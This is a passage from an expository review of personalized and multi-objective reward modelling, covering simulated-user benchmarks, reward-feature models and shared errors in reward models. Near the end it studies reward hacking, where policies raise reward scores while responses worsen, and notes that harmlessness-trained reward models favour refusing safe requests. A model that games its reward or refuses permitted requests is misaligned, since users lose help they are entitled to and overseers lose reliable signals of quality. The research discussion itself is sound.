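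*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a model that edits other models' responses. (It is unrelated to the Meta-Aligner method described above.) The editor's prompt contains a question, a draft answer and a list of objectives described in words, with an instruction to improve the answer on those objectives. Yang and colleagues took pairs of responses, listed the objectives on which one was better, and trained the editor to turn the worse response into the better one. They shuffled the list each time so that the editor would rely on the descriptions, not their order.

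They trained the editor on UltraFeedback's four attributes, then used it to edit 2,700 responses from Llama-2-Chat-70B. They added six new objectives to the original four, one at a time: being specific, factual, readable, fair, free of repetition, and suitable in length. GPT-4 compared each edited response with a reference answer from the dataset.

With a 7-billion-parameter editor, the win rate rose by 25 percentage points for specificity, 18 for readability and 15 for factual accuracy. Each objective's win rate jumped when its description was added to the list, so the editor seems to have used the descriptions rather than just improving the text in general. With all ten objectives on the list, win rates for the six new ones rose by an average of 14 points.

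Larger editors did much better on the new objectives. The 1.1-billion-parameter editor improved little on most of them. Across all six, the average win rate was 48.5% for the 7-billion-parameter editor and 61.25% for the 13-billion-parameter one, which also handled length better than the smaller editors. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger models' better understanding of instructions.

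Adding fairness to the list made responses less readable and less factual, and win rates were generally higher on the trained objectives than on the new ones. Some of the new objectives were also similar to trained ones. Factual accuracy, for example, is close to truthfulness, which the editor had trained on. Length is further from anything in the training list, and the smaller editors did badly on it. Because the editor takes a list without weights, the test can't show whether a model could give a new objective 20% of the weight and an old one 80%.

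Lee and colleagues later tried something closer to that. They took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the text in front of the prompt to ask for percentages of humor and helpfulness. The policy's scores covered four to five times as wide a range as the base model's with the same instructions. They conclude that the policy learned to read a stated preference and act on it. But helpfulness belongs to both pairs, so only one attribute was new. Their humor score is also higher for short, casual replies than for long explanations, so a policy that had learned to move between detailed answers and brief refusals might score well on humor without being funnier.

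In a comparison by He et al. on harmlessness and helpfulness, MetaAligner had a hypervolume of 3.4 and their own model had 10.2. This result is weak evidence about new objectives because neither attribute was new. MetaAligner also can't take numerical weights as input, so it can't produce the range of trade-offs that would raise its hypervolume. He et al. trained another model with a different method and only at equal weights, and its single trade-off gave a similar hypervolume of 3.7.

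## Predicting the choices of simulated users with unseen weights

Unlike a conditioned policy, a preference predictor doesn't receive the weights as input. After learning from many users, it must use a few of a new user's choices to predict that user's other choices, or to produce a response the user would like. Researchers mostly study this with simulated users, because a program can create thousands of them, each with a known true weighting.

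The earlier example with responses A, B and C shows how a user's choices narrow down their weighting. B ties with C at a helpfulness weight of about 0.333 and with A at 0.625, so a user who prefers B to both must have a weight in between. Asking the same user to choose between A and C would show which side of 0.5 the weight is on. With more attributes, each choice still rules out the weightings on one side of a boundary, but estimating the weighting precisely takes more choices. If the user sometimes picks the lower-scoring response, as in the Bradley–Terry model, a choice only makes some weightings less likely.

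### How PersonalLLM creates its users

PersonalLLM, a benchmark built by Zollo and colleagues, has 10,402 open-ended prompts, 1,000 of them reserved for testing. More than three quarters of the prompts come from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Eight of the best language models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, each answered every prompt, and ten public reward models scored all the answers. Zollo and colleagues used strong models so that choosing between answers would depend on taste rather than on spotting a bad one.

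Each simulated user's score for a response is a weighted mixture of these ten reward models' scores instead of attribute scores, so a weight of 0.7 has no plain meaning such as "70% harmless". The reward models' scores are raw, so a weight's influence again depends on their units.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, the same kind that Gupta and colleagues used to choose training weightings. Its setting $\alpha$ controls how concentrated each user's weights are. One way to measure concentration is the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 if a single reward model has all the weight and 0.1 if all ten count equally. For ten reward models, its average is

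$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^2\Big] = \frac{\alpha + 1}{10\alpha + 1}$$

| $\alpha$ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sum of squared weights | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

A user's largest weight is at least as large as this sum. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, call users drawn at $\alpha = 0.1$ "near uniform", but these users' largest weights average at least 0.55.

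The test users have new weightings, but they come from the same distribution as the earlier users. Zollo and colleagues drew both their 10,000 past users and their 1,000 test users at $\alpha = 0.05$. At very low $\alpha$, even the weightings are hardly new. Bose and colleagues trained on 1,000 users and tested on another 1,000. At $\alpha = 0.001$, nearly every user follows just one of the ten reward models, so each test user has about 100 near copies in the training data, and predicting that user's choices only requires recognizing which of the ten types they belong to.

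Later papers use the benchmark with different settings, so their accuracies aren't comparable. *PerSPL* (2026) has 100 training users and 100 new ones at $\alpha = 0.1$, while *PAFO* (2026) sets $\alpha$ to 0.001 to get more extreme preferences. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests on 100 training users and 20 new ones but reports one accuracy for both groups combined, which could hide a drop on the new users.

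### Diversity and realism

Another way to simulate users is persona prompting, in which a model judges responses as if it were a person of a given age, profession or background. Zollo and colleagues compared 1,000 PersonalLLM users with 500 personas. A single response won a majority of the votes on close to 90% of prompts with personas, but on only about half with PersonalLLM users. At least five of the eight responses were someone's favorite on roughly 30% of prompts with personas and 60% with PersonalLLM users.

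The second measure favors the larger population, because each extra user is another chance for an unpopular response to get a vote. The comparison is also between ten reward models and one, because all the personas shared a single reward model. Disagreement doesn't prove that the simulated users are realistic, since reward models can also disagree by making different mistakes.

To check how realistic their simulated users were, Zollo and colleagues gave them multiple-choice survey questions from OpinionQA, a dataset that includes the answers of a large and varied group of people. For each question, they compared the simulated users' answers with the people's answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move between answers, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The representativeness score is one minus this distance. If 60% of people and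 80% of simulated users choose the first of two answers, 0.2 of the probability has to move, so the score is 0.8.

The simulated users scored 0.839 against the overall US population, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. They also represented 59 of 60 demographic groups better than the four language models in the comparison did. But high scores are easy to get. Users who answered the example question by flipping a coin would score 0.9. Ada, one of the smallest GPT-3 models, scored 0.817 for white Americans, compared with 0.832 for the simulated users and 0.699 for text-davinci-003, a much more capable model.

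The score also compares whole populations, so it can't show whether any simulated user answers as a particular real person would. In *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, users role-played by GPT-4o roughly matched people's overall rankings of models but predicted individual judgments poorly.

Zollo and colleagues don't claim that the simulated users in PersonalLLM are realistic. They compare the benchmark to ImageNet, an image-recognition dataset that includes 120 breeds of dog. Few people need a program to tell that many breeds apart, but methods that did better on ImageNet also did better in real applications. Zollo and colleagues expect the same of PersonalLLM, and tests on real people can check whether they are right.

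### Borrowing from similar users

Zollo and colleagues also tried to generate responses that the simulated users would like. They put examples of responses a user had liked into the prompt of a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and scored its new response under the user's weighting. Examples helped even when they were responses the user had disliked, wrongly labelled as liked. All eight models that wrote the examples were stronger than the chat model, so it could improve by imitating them without learning anything about the user. An improvement over a prompt with no examples is therefore weak evidence of personalization.

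A second experiment gave each new user a history of five random prompts, possibly unrelated to the next question. The program represented each user by the average direction from losing to winning responses in an embedding space, where similar texts lie close together. It then found the 20 most similar past users and took three of their liked responses to related prompts. This worked slightly better than using the new user's own history. Some of that gain may come from the related prompts instead of the similar users. Taking responses to related prompts from randomly chosen past users would separate the two effects.

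### Shared features and personal weights

Training a separate reward model for each person is another option, but one person rarely provides enough data. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, trained such models on people's past writing. On a product-review task, the personal models' scores tracked similarity to the user's actual writing slightly better, on average, than those of one model trained on everyone. But for a quarter of the users, the personal model gave nearly the same score to everything.

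Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, instead share most of the model between users. Their reward-feature model learns a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ that is the same for everyone and a vector of weights $w_h$ for each user $h$. The probability that this user prefers the first of two responses is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, h) = \sigma\big(w_h^\top\,[\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)]\big)$$

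Training fits the features and every rater's weights together. For a new user, the program fits only the weights, using the same logistic regression as Shenfeld and colleagues. This regression can't get stuck in a false minimum and has few unknowns, so a few choices can be enough to fit the weights. Raters never have to explain their preferences or name the features.

Shenfeld et al. and Bose et al. developed nearly the same model at about the same time. The version in *LoRe* requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Barreto et al. allow negative weights, so one feature can serve both people who like long answers and people who dislike them, whereas *LoRe* needs two opposite features.

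### More choices can't replace more raters

Barreto and colleagues also analyzed how well performance on the training data predicts performance on the whole population. Suppose $m$ raters, drawn at random from the population, each label $n$ pairs. Let $\hat{L}$ be a predictor's average loss on those pairs and $L$ its average loss over everyone, on a scale from 0 to 1. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

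$$|L - \hat{L}| \;\le\; \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies across one rater's choices, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. Extra choices per rater shrink only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term, because $n$ doesn't divide $V_{\text{between}}$. The next table uses invented values of 0.04 for $V_{\text{within}}$ and 0.01 for $V_{\text{between}}$, with $\delta = 0.05$.

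| Raters | Choices per rater | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.150 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 0.148 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

With 20 raters, even unlimited labelling barely helps, because those 20 may differ from other people. Spreading the same 1,000 choices over more raters cuts the bound by a factor of seven. One choice per rater is best by this measure, but a model with personal weights can learn very little about a rater from a single choice, so a real dataset needs several from each.

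This bound applies to a predictor fixed in advance. For a predictor chosen by training, Barreto and colleagues prove a similar bound with an extra term that grows with the model's flexibility. A model that distinguishes between users is more flexible than one that doesn't, so if all users agree, it may need more data without predicting any better. Both bounds require the raters to be a random sample of the people the model will serve, so neither is guaranteed to hold if that population changes.

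### Thirteen simple tastes

Barreto and colleagues tested the model with simulated users whose tastes they knew exactly. They computed 13 features of the responses in UltraFeedback, including length, the share of letters that are vowels, the share of adverbs, and the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user has a weight of +1 (like) or −1 (dislike) for each feature, which allows 8,192 different users. In the standard setting, 60 raters supplied the training choices and 500 other users were held out. Each user had a 70% chance of liking each feature.

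These held-out users are more novel than those in PersonalLLM at low $\alpha$. The chance that two users agree on all 13 features is $0.58^{13}$, or about 0.08%, so at most about 5% of the held-out users match one of the 60 raters exactly. Most have a combination of likes and dislikes that no rater has, though each like or dislike is common among the raters.

The reward-feature model wasn't given the 13 features, so in this test it learned 32 of its own. After seeing 10 choices from a new user, it correctly predicted 70.5% of that user's other choices. A single reward model for all users, built on the same 2-billion-parameter language model, correctly predicted 62.6%.

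| Choices from the new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reward-feature model | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 77.7% | 79.0% |

With five choices or fewer, the personalized model was less accurate than the single model for everyone. Many combinations of 13 tastes fit a few choices equally well, and the logistic regression returns only one of them. A safer method would start from the population's average weights and move away from them only as evidence accumulates.

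The other methods did worse with 10 choices. Fitting a new final layer for each user on top of the single reward model reached 62.9%, which was no real improvement. That model had learned its features from everyone's pooled choices, so it probably never represented qualities that some users liked and others disliked. Two methods that also had to fit a small neural network to the new users' data reached 55.4% and 52.4%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the 10 choices in their prompts, did about as well as guessing. Barreto and colleagues suspect that these models applied their usual standard for a good answer, which has little to do with vowels. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the result may not hold today.

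One run also drew the held-out users from a different population than the training raters. The held-out users liked each feature with probability 0.65, while the probability for the training raters varied. Accuracy fell for both models as the two populations moved apart, but it fell much more for the single reward model, especially as the raters' probability approached 0.5. At 0.5, likes and dislikes cancel out, leaving no average preference to learn. The reward-feature model can still learn the features because its input identifies the rater who made each choice. The shift changed only how common each taste was, and no user had a taste for anything outside the 13 features.

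### Holding out a whole reward model

Barreto and colleagues then used public reward models as the raters, eight on UltraFeedback and the original ten on PersonalLLM. They trained on all but one and treated the remaining one as a new user with 50 choices, repeating this for each reward model. This is a harder test than drawing a new weighting of known reward models, because the left-out model need not resemble any combination of the others. It is equivalent to putting all the weight on an attribute that had no weight in training.

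The gains were less consistent than in the 13-feature test. In most cases the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both the single reward model and the version with a new final layer.

These results cover only prompts on which the eight reward models were closely split. Reward models agree on many pairs, which leaves nothing to personalize, so Barreto and colleagues removed every pair on which two or fewer models went against the majority. Only 5–3 and 4–4 splits remained. On these, a predictor that always picked the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen reward model at most 62.5% of the time, compared with at least 75% on the removed pairs. Personalization therefore probably helps less on ordinary prompts than it did in these tests.

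Barreto and colleagues applied the filter before leaving out a reward model, which affects the pairs that remain. Suppose the seven training models split 5–2 on a pair. If the eighth had agreed with the five, only two models would have disagreed with the majority, and the filter would have removed the pair. The left-out model therefore agreed with the two on every 5–2 pair that remains. With ten reward models, the same happens on every 7–2 split. So on the remaining pairs where the training models agree most, the left-out model always disagrees with their majority, which puts a single reward model trained on that majority at a disadvantage. Filtering only on the training models' votes would avoid this.

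### When users are linear by construction

PersonalLLM simulates each user's preferences as a weighted sum of ten scores. The reward-feature model and *LoRe* also represent a user's preferences as a weighted sum of a few scores, so their success on this benchmark could come partly from that shared structure.

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a useful comparison because it doesn't assume a weighted sum. An encoder network maps a user's past choices to a probability distribution over short vectors that summarize the user. The reward model takes a vector drawn from that distribution as an extra input and can combine it with the response in any way it has learned. This random sampling encourages the reward model to give sensible scores for vectors between those of the training users. Adapting to a new user takes one pass through the encoder,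 with no fitting.

Bose and colleagues compared the methods on PersonalLLM. Each training user made 45 choices and each new user made nine. Every choice was between that user's best and worst of the eight responses. The table shows accuracy on new users.

| Method | $\alpha = 0.001$ | $\alpha = 0.01$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 86.4% | 87.2% | 93.1% |
| VPL | 86.5% | 84.1% | 92.8% |
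| *LoRe* | 93.3% | 93.6% | 96.1% |

*LoRe* did almost as well on new users as on its training users, as expected when both come from one distribution. A single model for everyone was already right at least 86% of the time, so these users agree on most pairs of a best and a worst response. The exact figures should be treated with caution because Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, could not reproduce *LoRe*'s published accuracies on other data. Bose and colleagues told them that a bug in the released preprocessing code had affected those accuracies.

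Barreto and colleagues compared their linear model with VPL on four simulated users, each of whom judged responses by one of UltraFeedback's ratings. The linear form didn't help, as their model scored 61.6% and VPL 61.5%. But the same four users appeared in training and testing, so the comparison measures how well each method recognizes familiar users and doesn't test either method on new ones.

The features in a linear model can be complicated functions of the text, and with one feature per training user the model could represent any set of training users exactly. The main restriction is on new users, whose preferences must be a linear combination of features learned from others. In PersonalLLM, ten features are always enough to meet this restriction. A fairer comparison would include users who do not meet it, such as users who combine scores by a geometric mean or whose weights depend on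 the prompt. For example, a user might care about harmlessness in medical questions and about humor elsewhere. If *LoRe* kept its lead over VPL among such users, the match between the method and the benchmark would not explain that lead.

VPL can also stop personalizing when each user provides few choices, because the encoder may produce nearly the same vector for everyone. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its encoder also produces a distribution for each user, but the method turns that distribution into weights on shared reward functions, based on its distance from a set of learned reference distributions. Training gives less influence to pairs on which the user's reward is uncertain. The method beat VPL, *LoRe* and Shenfeld and colleagues' method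 on PersonalLLM and on two datasets of real people's choices, for both familiar and new users.

### Real people as the held-out users

Barreto and colleagues conjectured that their model's advantage would grow if real people replaced the reward models. Each reward model was trained on many people's choices, which probably smoothed out individual differences. Later tests on real people have found much smaller gains than the simulations did, and some have found none.

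The most favorable result comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who learned their features from synthetic data and then recruited 28 volunteers. After 15 choices from each volunteer, the program rewrote GPT-4o's answers to suit that person. The volunteers preferred the rewritten answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. But the experiment did not compare these answers with ones rewritten to suit the average volunteer, so some of the preference may reflect changes that nearly everyone liked.

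*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on two datasets. PRISM contains conversations with participants from 75 countries, and the paper used 1,287 of these participants, with about six conversations each. In the Reddit dataset, 40 annotators compared summaries of posts. Cai and colleagues held out half the people in each dataset, and each held-out person provided a few choices. Their method, meta reward modeling, learns starting weights that work well for a new user after a single small step towards that user's choices. The Reddit column shows results with 150 choices per training user.

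| Method | New people, PRISM | New people, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.9% |
| *LoRe* | 63.1% | 68.8% |
| Meta reward modeling | 64.9% | 69.5% |

On PRISM, VPL and *LoRe* did no better than a model that ignores the user's identity, and the best method in the table beat that model by less than a point. When built on a newer reward model, meta reward modeling reached 65.2% on PRISM and 69.8% on Reddit. Bose and colleagues had reported 71.0% for *LoRe* on new PRISM users, ten points above their single model. That lead disappeared in Cai and colleagues' rerun, which is consistent with the preprocessing bug having inflated it.

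Few choices per person could explain the small gains, so data with more choices is a better test. Eldagla and colleagues used Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, and selected 200 people with a median of 225 pairs each. Their method splits each person's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal deviation from it:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

Setting every deviation to zero, which removes the personal part, changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within the noise, even for people with at least 250 pairs. For 60 held-out people, fitting a deviation never beat using the shared weights alone. Fitting one from five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and very few choices also hurt the reward-feature model in simulation. The shared weights, however, were 2.9 points more accurate on the held-out people than the original reward model.

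The same method worked well when Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 users who each liked or disliked various concepts in a response. These users disagreed on which response was better in 37% of the pairs. One set of weights for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while personal weights predicted 91%. They also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. PRISM therefore has enough choices per person to reveal a strong preference of this kind, though the method could still miss a weaker one.

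Finding the planted preference doesn't show that the embeddings capture real differences between people. Eldagla and colleagues, like Cai and colleagues, didn't train a language model on individual choices. They used fixed embeddings from a reward model that had learned a single standard of quality, and added the artificial preference directly to those embeddings. If the embeddings had lost the qualities on which real people differ, the planted preference would still be easy to find, but the real ones would not. In the 13-feature test, features learned without distinguishing between raters failed in this way. Repeating the Community Alignment test with features trained on individual people's choices would show whether people's preferences really don't differ or the embeddings just don't capture the differences.

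## How the choice of reward models affects the results

If a reward model's embeddings have lost the qualities on which people differ, no set of weights can recover them. The same problem can affect tests that involve no human choices. In the ArmoRM test that Xu and colleagues designed and Sahu and Wells repeated, ArmoRM supplies the attributes, the scores used to make the training labels, and the scores used for the final results. The emotion tests use a small classifier in the same way. An error in the scoring model can therefore affect the training labels without showing up in the results, because the final scores contain the same error.

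### One backbone with 19 outputs

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM in two stages. They started from an existing Llama-3 8B reward model that predicts overall preference, froze its network (the backbone), and added one linear layer with 19 outputs. They then fitted this layer to eight datasets' ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

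The backbone turns a prompt and a response into a list of 4,096 numbers, $f(x,y)$. Each output is a weighted sum of those numbers, with its own coefficients $u_k$, so a mixture of outputs is one too:

$$r_k(x,y) = u_k^\top f(x,y), \qquad r_w(x,y) = \Big(\sum_k w_k u_k\Big)^{\!\top} f(x,y)$$

If the backbone produces the same numbers for an accurate answer and a fluent but false one, all 19 outputs give the two answers equal scores, and so does every weighting of those outputs. The backbone was trained only to predict which response people preferred overall, so it did not have to separate qualities that usually occur together.

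In the second stage, a small gating network takes the prompt as input and assigns each output a weight. It can give more weight to safety when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and more to helpfulness when the prompt is a mathematics problem. Most of the outputs correlated strongly with verbosity, so before weighting them, Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity output from each, chosen to bring the correlation to zero on UltraFeedback. The finished model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, compared with 83.6 for the model that supplied its backbone.

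Xu and colleagues built their mixtures from the first-stage outputs, which come before the verbosity correction. Of their five test scores, only ArmoRM's overall score includes that correction.

### Attributes that are new only in name

Reward model outputs that share a backbone can share errors. Suppose two outputs each equal the quality they are meant to measure plus the same error, $r_1 = a_1 + e$ and $r_2 = a_2 + e$, where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $e$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If training favors responses with high $r_1$, then on average half of any gain in $r_1$ comes from $a_1$ and half from $e$. A one-point gain in $r_1$ therefore comes with a half-point gain in $r_2$, even though $a_2$ hasn't changed. The tester would conclude that the policy had generalized to a quality it was never trained on.

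*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* reports measured correlations between helpfulness and other attributes. The researchers used models that had not yet had preference training to generate one response to each of 400 prompts, then scored the responses with ArmoRM. They also counted how often the ratings in the original datasets favored different responses on the two attributes, excluding ties. The third column below gives the flip rate predicted by the earlier formula from each correlation when all the weight moves from helpfulness to the other attribute.

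| Attribute paired with helpfulness | Correlation of ArmoRM scores | Implied flip rate | Conflicts in the dataset's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.98 | 6% | 3% |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.91 | 14% | 7% |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.10 | 47% | 20% |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.16 | 55% | 23% |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.88 | 16% | 16% |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.85 | 17% | 18% |
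| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.81 | 20% | 19% |

The implied conflict rates are rough because the correlations compare responses to different prompts. For UltraFeedback, they are within about a percentage point of the rates in GPT-4's ratings. For HelpSteer, they are at least twice the rates in the human ratings, perhaps partly because leaving out ties removes many close pairs. ArmoRM therefore doesn't seem to have merged attributes that were distinct in its training data. Correctness nearly duplicates helpfulness in the human ratings too.

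This makes the five-score test easier than it looks. Four of its scores are helpfulness, correctness, coherence and honesty, and the last three correlate at 0.85 or more with helpfulness. Complexity and verbosity, which are nearly independent of helpfulness, are not among the five. For a policy trained on helpfulness and correctness, few labels change when the tester moves to "unseen" coherence. The mixture of truthfulness and complexity is a harder starting point, because half of its weight is on an attribute that is a poor predictor of the others.

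Accurate correlations don't rule out shared errors, because the ratings can contain them too. If GPT-4 rated longer responses higher on everything, all four UltraFeedback attributes would share that preference. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* suggests that GPT-4's ratings follow length more closely than HelpSteer's human ratings. The strength of such a bias also depends on the responses. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found a strong link between verbosity and most outputs, but in the table above, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is slightly negative. A correction fitted to one set of responses may therefore not work on a newly trained policy's responses.

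### What a name leaves out

In practice, an attribute is whatever its scorer measures. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), the helpfulness score is the number of words divided by 150, capped at 1, so a 150-word answer about the wrong subject gets full marks. The experiments also score conciseness, so the conflict between helpfulness and conciseness is a conflict over length. The stated reason for scoring helpfulness by length is that, in earlier research, a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the gains from training on helpfulness.

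*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) lists 14 objectives, some of which, such as "deberta", are named after the reward model that supplies the score. The paper's helpfulness and harmlessness reward models agree with nearly 80% of the human choices in HH-RLHF. The experiments use the same public reward models for training and evaluation.

Two scorers for what is supposedly the same quality can also differ a lot. *Rewards-in-Context* (2024) used two versions of one public reward model, trained on very similar data, as a pair of positively correlated objectives. The two versions' scores on HH-RLHF correlated at only 0.60, lower than the correlation between ArmoRM's helpfulness and honesty outputs. These correlations were measured on different responses, so they aren't strictly comparable, but replacing the scorer may change more labels than replacing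 the attribute.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models, based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on the helpful half of HH-RLHF, the harmless half, or both. They tested all the models on public benchmarks. The next table shows average accuracy on six tests where guessing would score 50%. Each adversarial pair in LLMBar contains one response that follows the instruction and another that only looks better. XSTest measures whether a model can tell dangerous requests from safe ones that sound dangerous.

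| Test | Helpful | Harmless | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, easy pairs | 87% | 18% | 88% |
| LLMBar, natural pairs | 61% | 44% | 57% |
| LLMBar, manual adversarial pairs | 21% | 65% | 21% |
| LLMBar, neighbor adversarial pairs | 23% | 74% | 21% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| XSTest, should answer | 91% | 6% | 64% |

The harmless models did far better than the helpful ones on the adversarial tests of helpfulness. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive responses. But the harmless models were right on only 18% of the easy AlpacaEval pairs, much worse than guessing. A model that always chose the less impressive-looking response would show the same pattern, failing when the more impressive response is better and succeeding when it is deceptive. In every row, the helpful and harmless accuracies add up to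 roughly 100%, as they would if one kind of model reversed the other's choices.

The mixed models often scored lower than the single-objective ones, mainly on harmlessness. They averaged about 50% across all the helpfulness tests, close to the helpful models' 51%, but about 61% on the harmlessness tests, compared with 71% for the harmless models. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that the mixed models were right on only 57% to 62% of the pairs that at least one single-objective model judged correctly. If the two single-objective models nearly always disagree, however, one of them is right on almost every pair. That percentage is then almost the same as the mixed model's overall accuracy, so it adds little evidence that the objectives interfere with each other.

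The models' internal activity provides better evidence of interference. About half of the neurons most active for one objective were also among the most active for the other, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons lowered the mixed models' accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4 on helpfulness tests. When Tanwar and Atanasova copied the neurons' activity from the helpful and harmless models into the mixed ones, the two copies tended to change harmlessness results in opposite directions, but this pattern hardly appeared on the helpfulness tests. All the models are small and old by current standards, so larger reward models may keep the two objectives more separate.

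The last row of the table matters most for a test that moves weight towards harmlessness. When a request is safe, these harmless models score a refusal higher 94% of the time, so a policy scored by a similar model could do well by refusing safe requests. Its high score would be a poor guide to whether people found it harmless in any useful sense.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Reward overoptimization, also called reward hacking, happens when training raises a policy's score but makes its responses worse. In the shared-error example, quality still rose even though half the gain in score came from error. Quality usually falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on.

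Suppose a reward model is trained only on answers shorter than 200 words, and the longer ones are usually better. The model learns to score longer answers higher. If quality peaks at 300 words, the model can't learn this from its data. A policy trained on these scores will improve at first, but once its answers exceed 300 words, they will get worse while their scores keep rising.

The standard experiment replaces the true reward, which nobody can measure, with a large reward model. The researcher uses this model to label a dataset, trains smaller reward models on the labels, optimizes a policy against one of them, and tracks the scores from both models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) and found that the large model's score rose at first and then fell while the small model's kept rising. Later that year, Coste and colleagues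 trained several reward models and optimized a conservative combination of their scores, such as the lowest. This reduced overoptimization, because a response had to exploit an error in all the models at once.

Such combinations help less when the models share their mistakes. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data, and they still disagreed when scoring the same pairs of responses. All ten used the same language model as a backbone and differed only in their final scoring layers, which had 20,480 parameters in total. Disagreement among the ten models, or among ArmoRM's 19 outputs, therefore can't reveal an error that comes from the shared backbone.

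DPO has the same weakness. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) analyze a case with three possible responses, one of which is bad and rarely compared with the others. If its true reward is one point below that of the response it is compared with, it still wins 27% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. When it wins, there are few other comparisons to correct the mistake, and DPO makes the bad response more likely. They prove that DPO and several related methods can lose more than 0.15 of true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least about 10%. Staying close to the reference model doesn't prevent this. The same kind of error can occur in the emotion test because Xu and colleagues drew its labels at random.

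Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (*Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation*, 2025) address both problems by training the policy to match explicit reward scores instead of preference labels. They use a family of reward models, in the hope that at least one is reasonable, and report better robustness to shifts in how people label preferences. Using a family accounts for uncertainty about who or what is scoring, which a single ArmoRM weighting does not.

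*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* shows that a scoring problem can easily look like a conflict between objectives. The researchers trained policies on helpfulness and one other UltraFeedback attribute at several weightings. The second attribute's score fell below the starting model's at every weighting, even though the high correlations in the earlier table suggested that both scores would improve. But the policies wrote responses of up to about 970 words, and in some settings over 95% of responses repeated a four-word sequence.

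The researchers then generated new responses from the same policies with a setting that discourages repetition. The responses became less than half as long, and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. For comparison, one of the successful HelpSteer training runs raised correctness by 0.07. Much of the apparent conflict was therefore due to how the policies generated text. The new responses may have been better, or ArmoRM may penalize repetition too heavily. The researchers say only an independent evaluator could settle this.

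### Good reward models disagree

A high benchmark score doesn't make one reward model a safe substitute for another. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), the best reward models choose the better response in 94% of cases on RewardBench and 84% on its harder successor, RewardBench 2. But they assign different scores to answers that are equally good. For example, a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 has several correct answers, and the benchmarks don't test whether a model scores them equally. When a test changes the weights, two such answers can swap ranks, which inflates the label flip rate.

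In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading reward models, including ArmoRM, to score every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer.

Some of the disagreement comes from the language model each reward model is built on. For the same question, a reward model built on Google's Gemma ranked variations of "Love" highest, while one from the same developer, trained on the same preferences but built on Meta's Llama, ranked variations of "Freedom" highest. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, confirmed the pattern with 54 versions of the question. On average, the ten answers that Gemma-based models scored highest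 included five words about relationships and none about individual achievement or freedom. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The difference persisted when the researchers trained new reward models on identical data, so reward models built on Llama may agree because they share a base model rather than because they are right. However, one-word answers are an unusual test, and differences in longer responses could be smaller.

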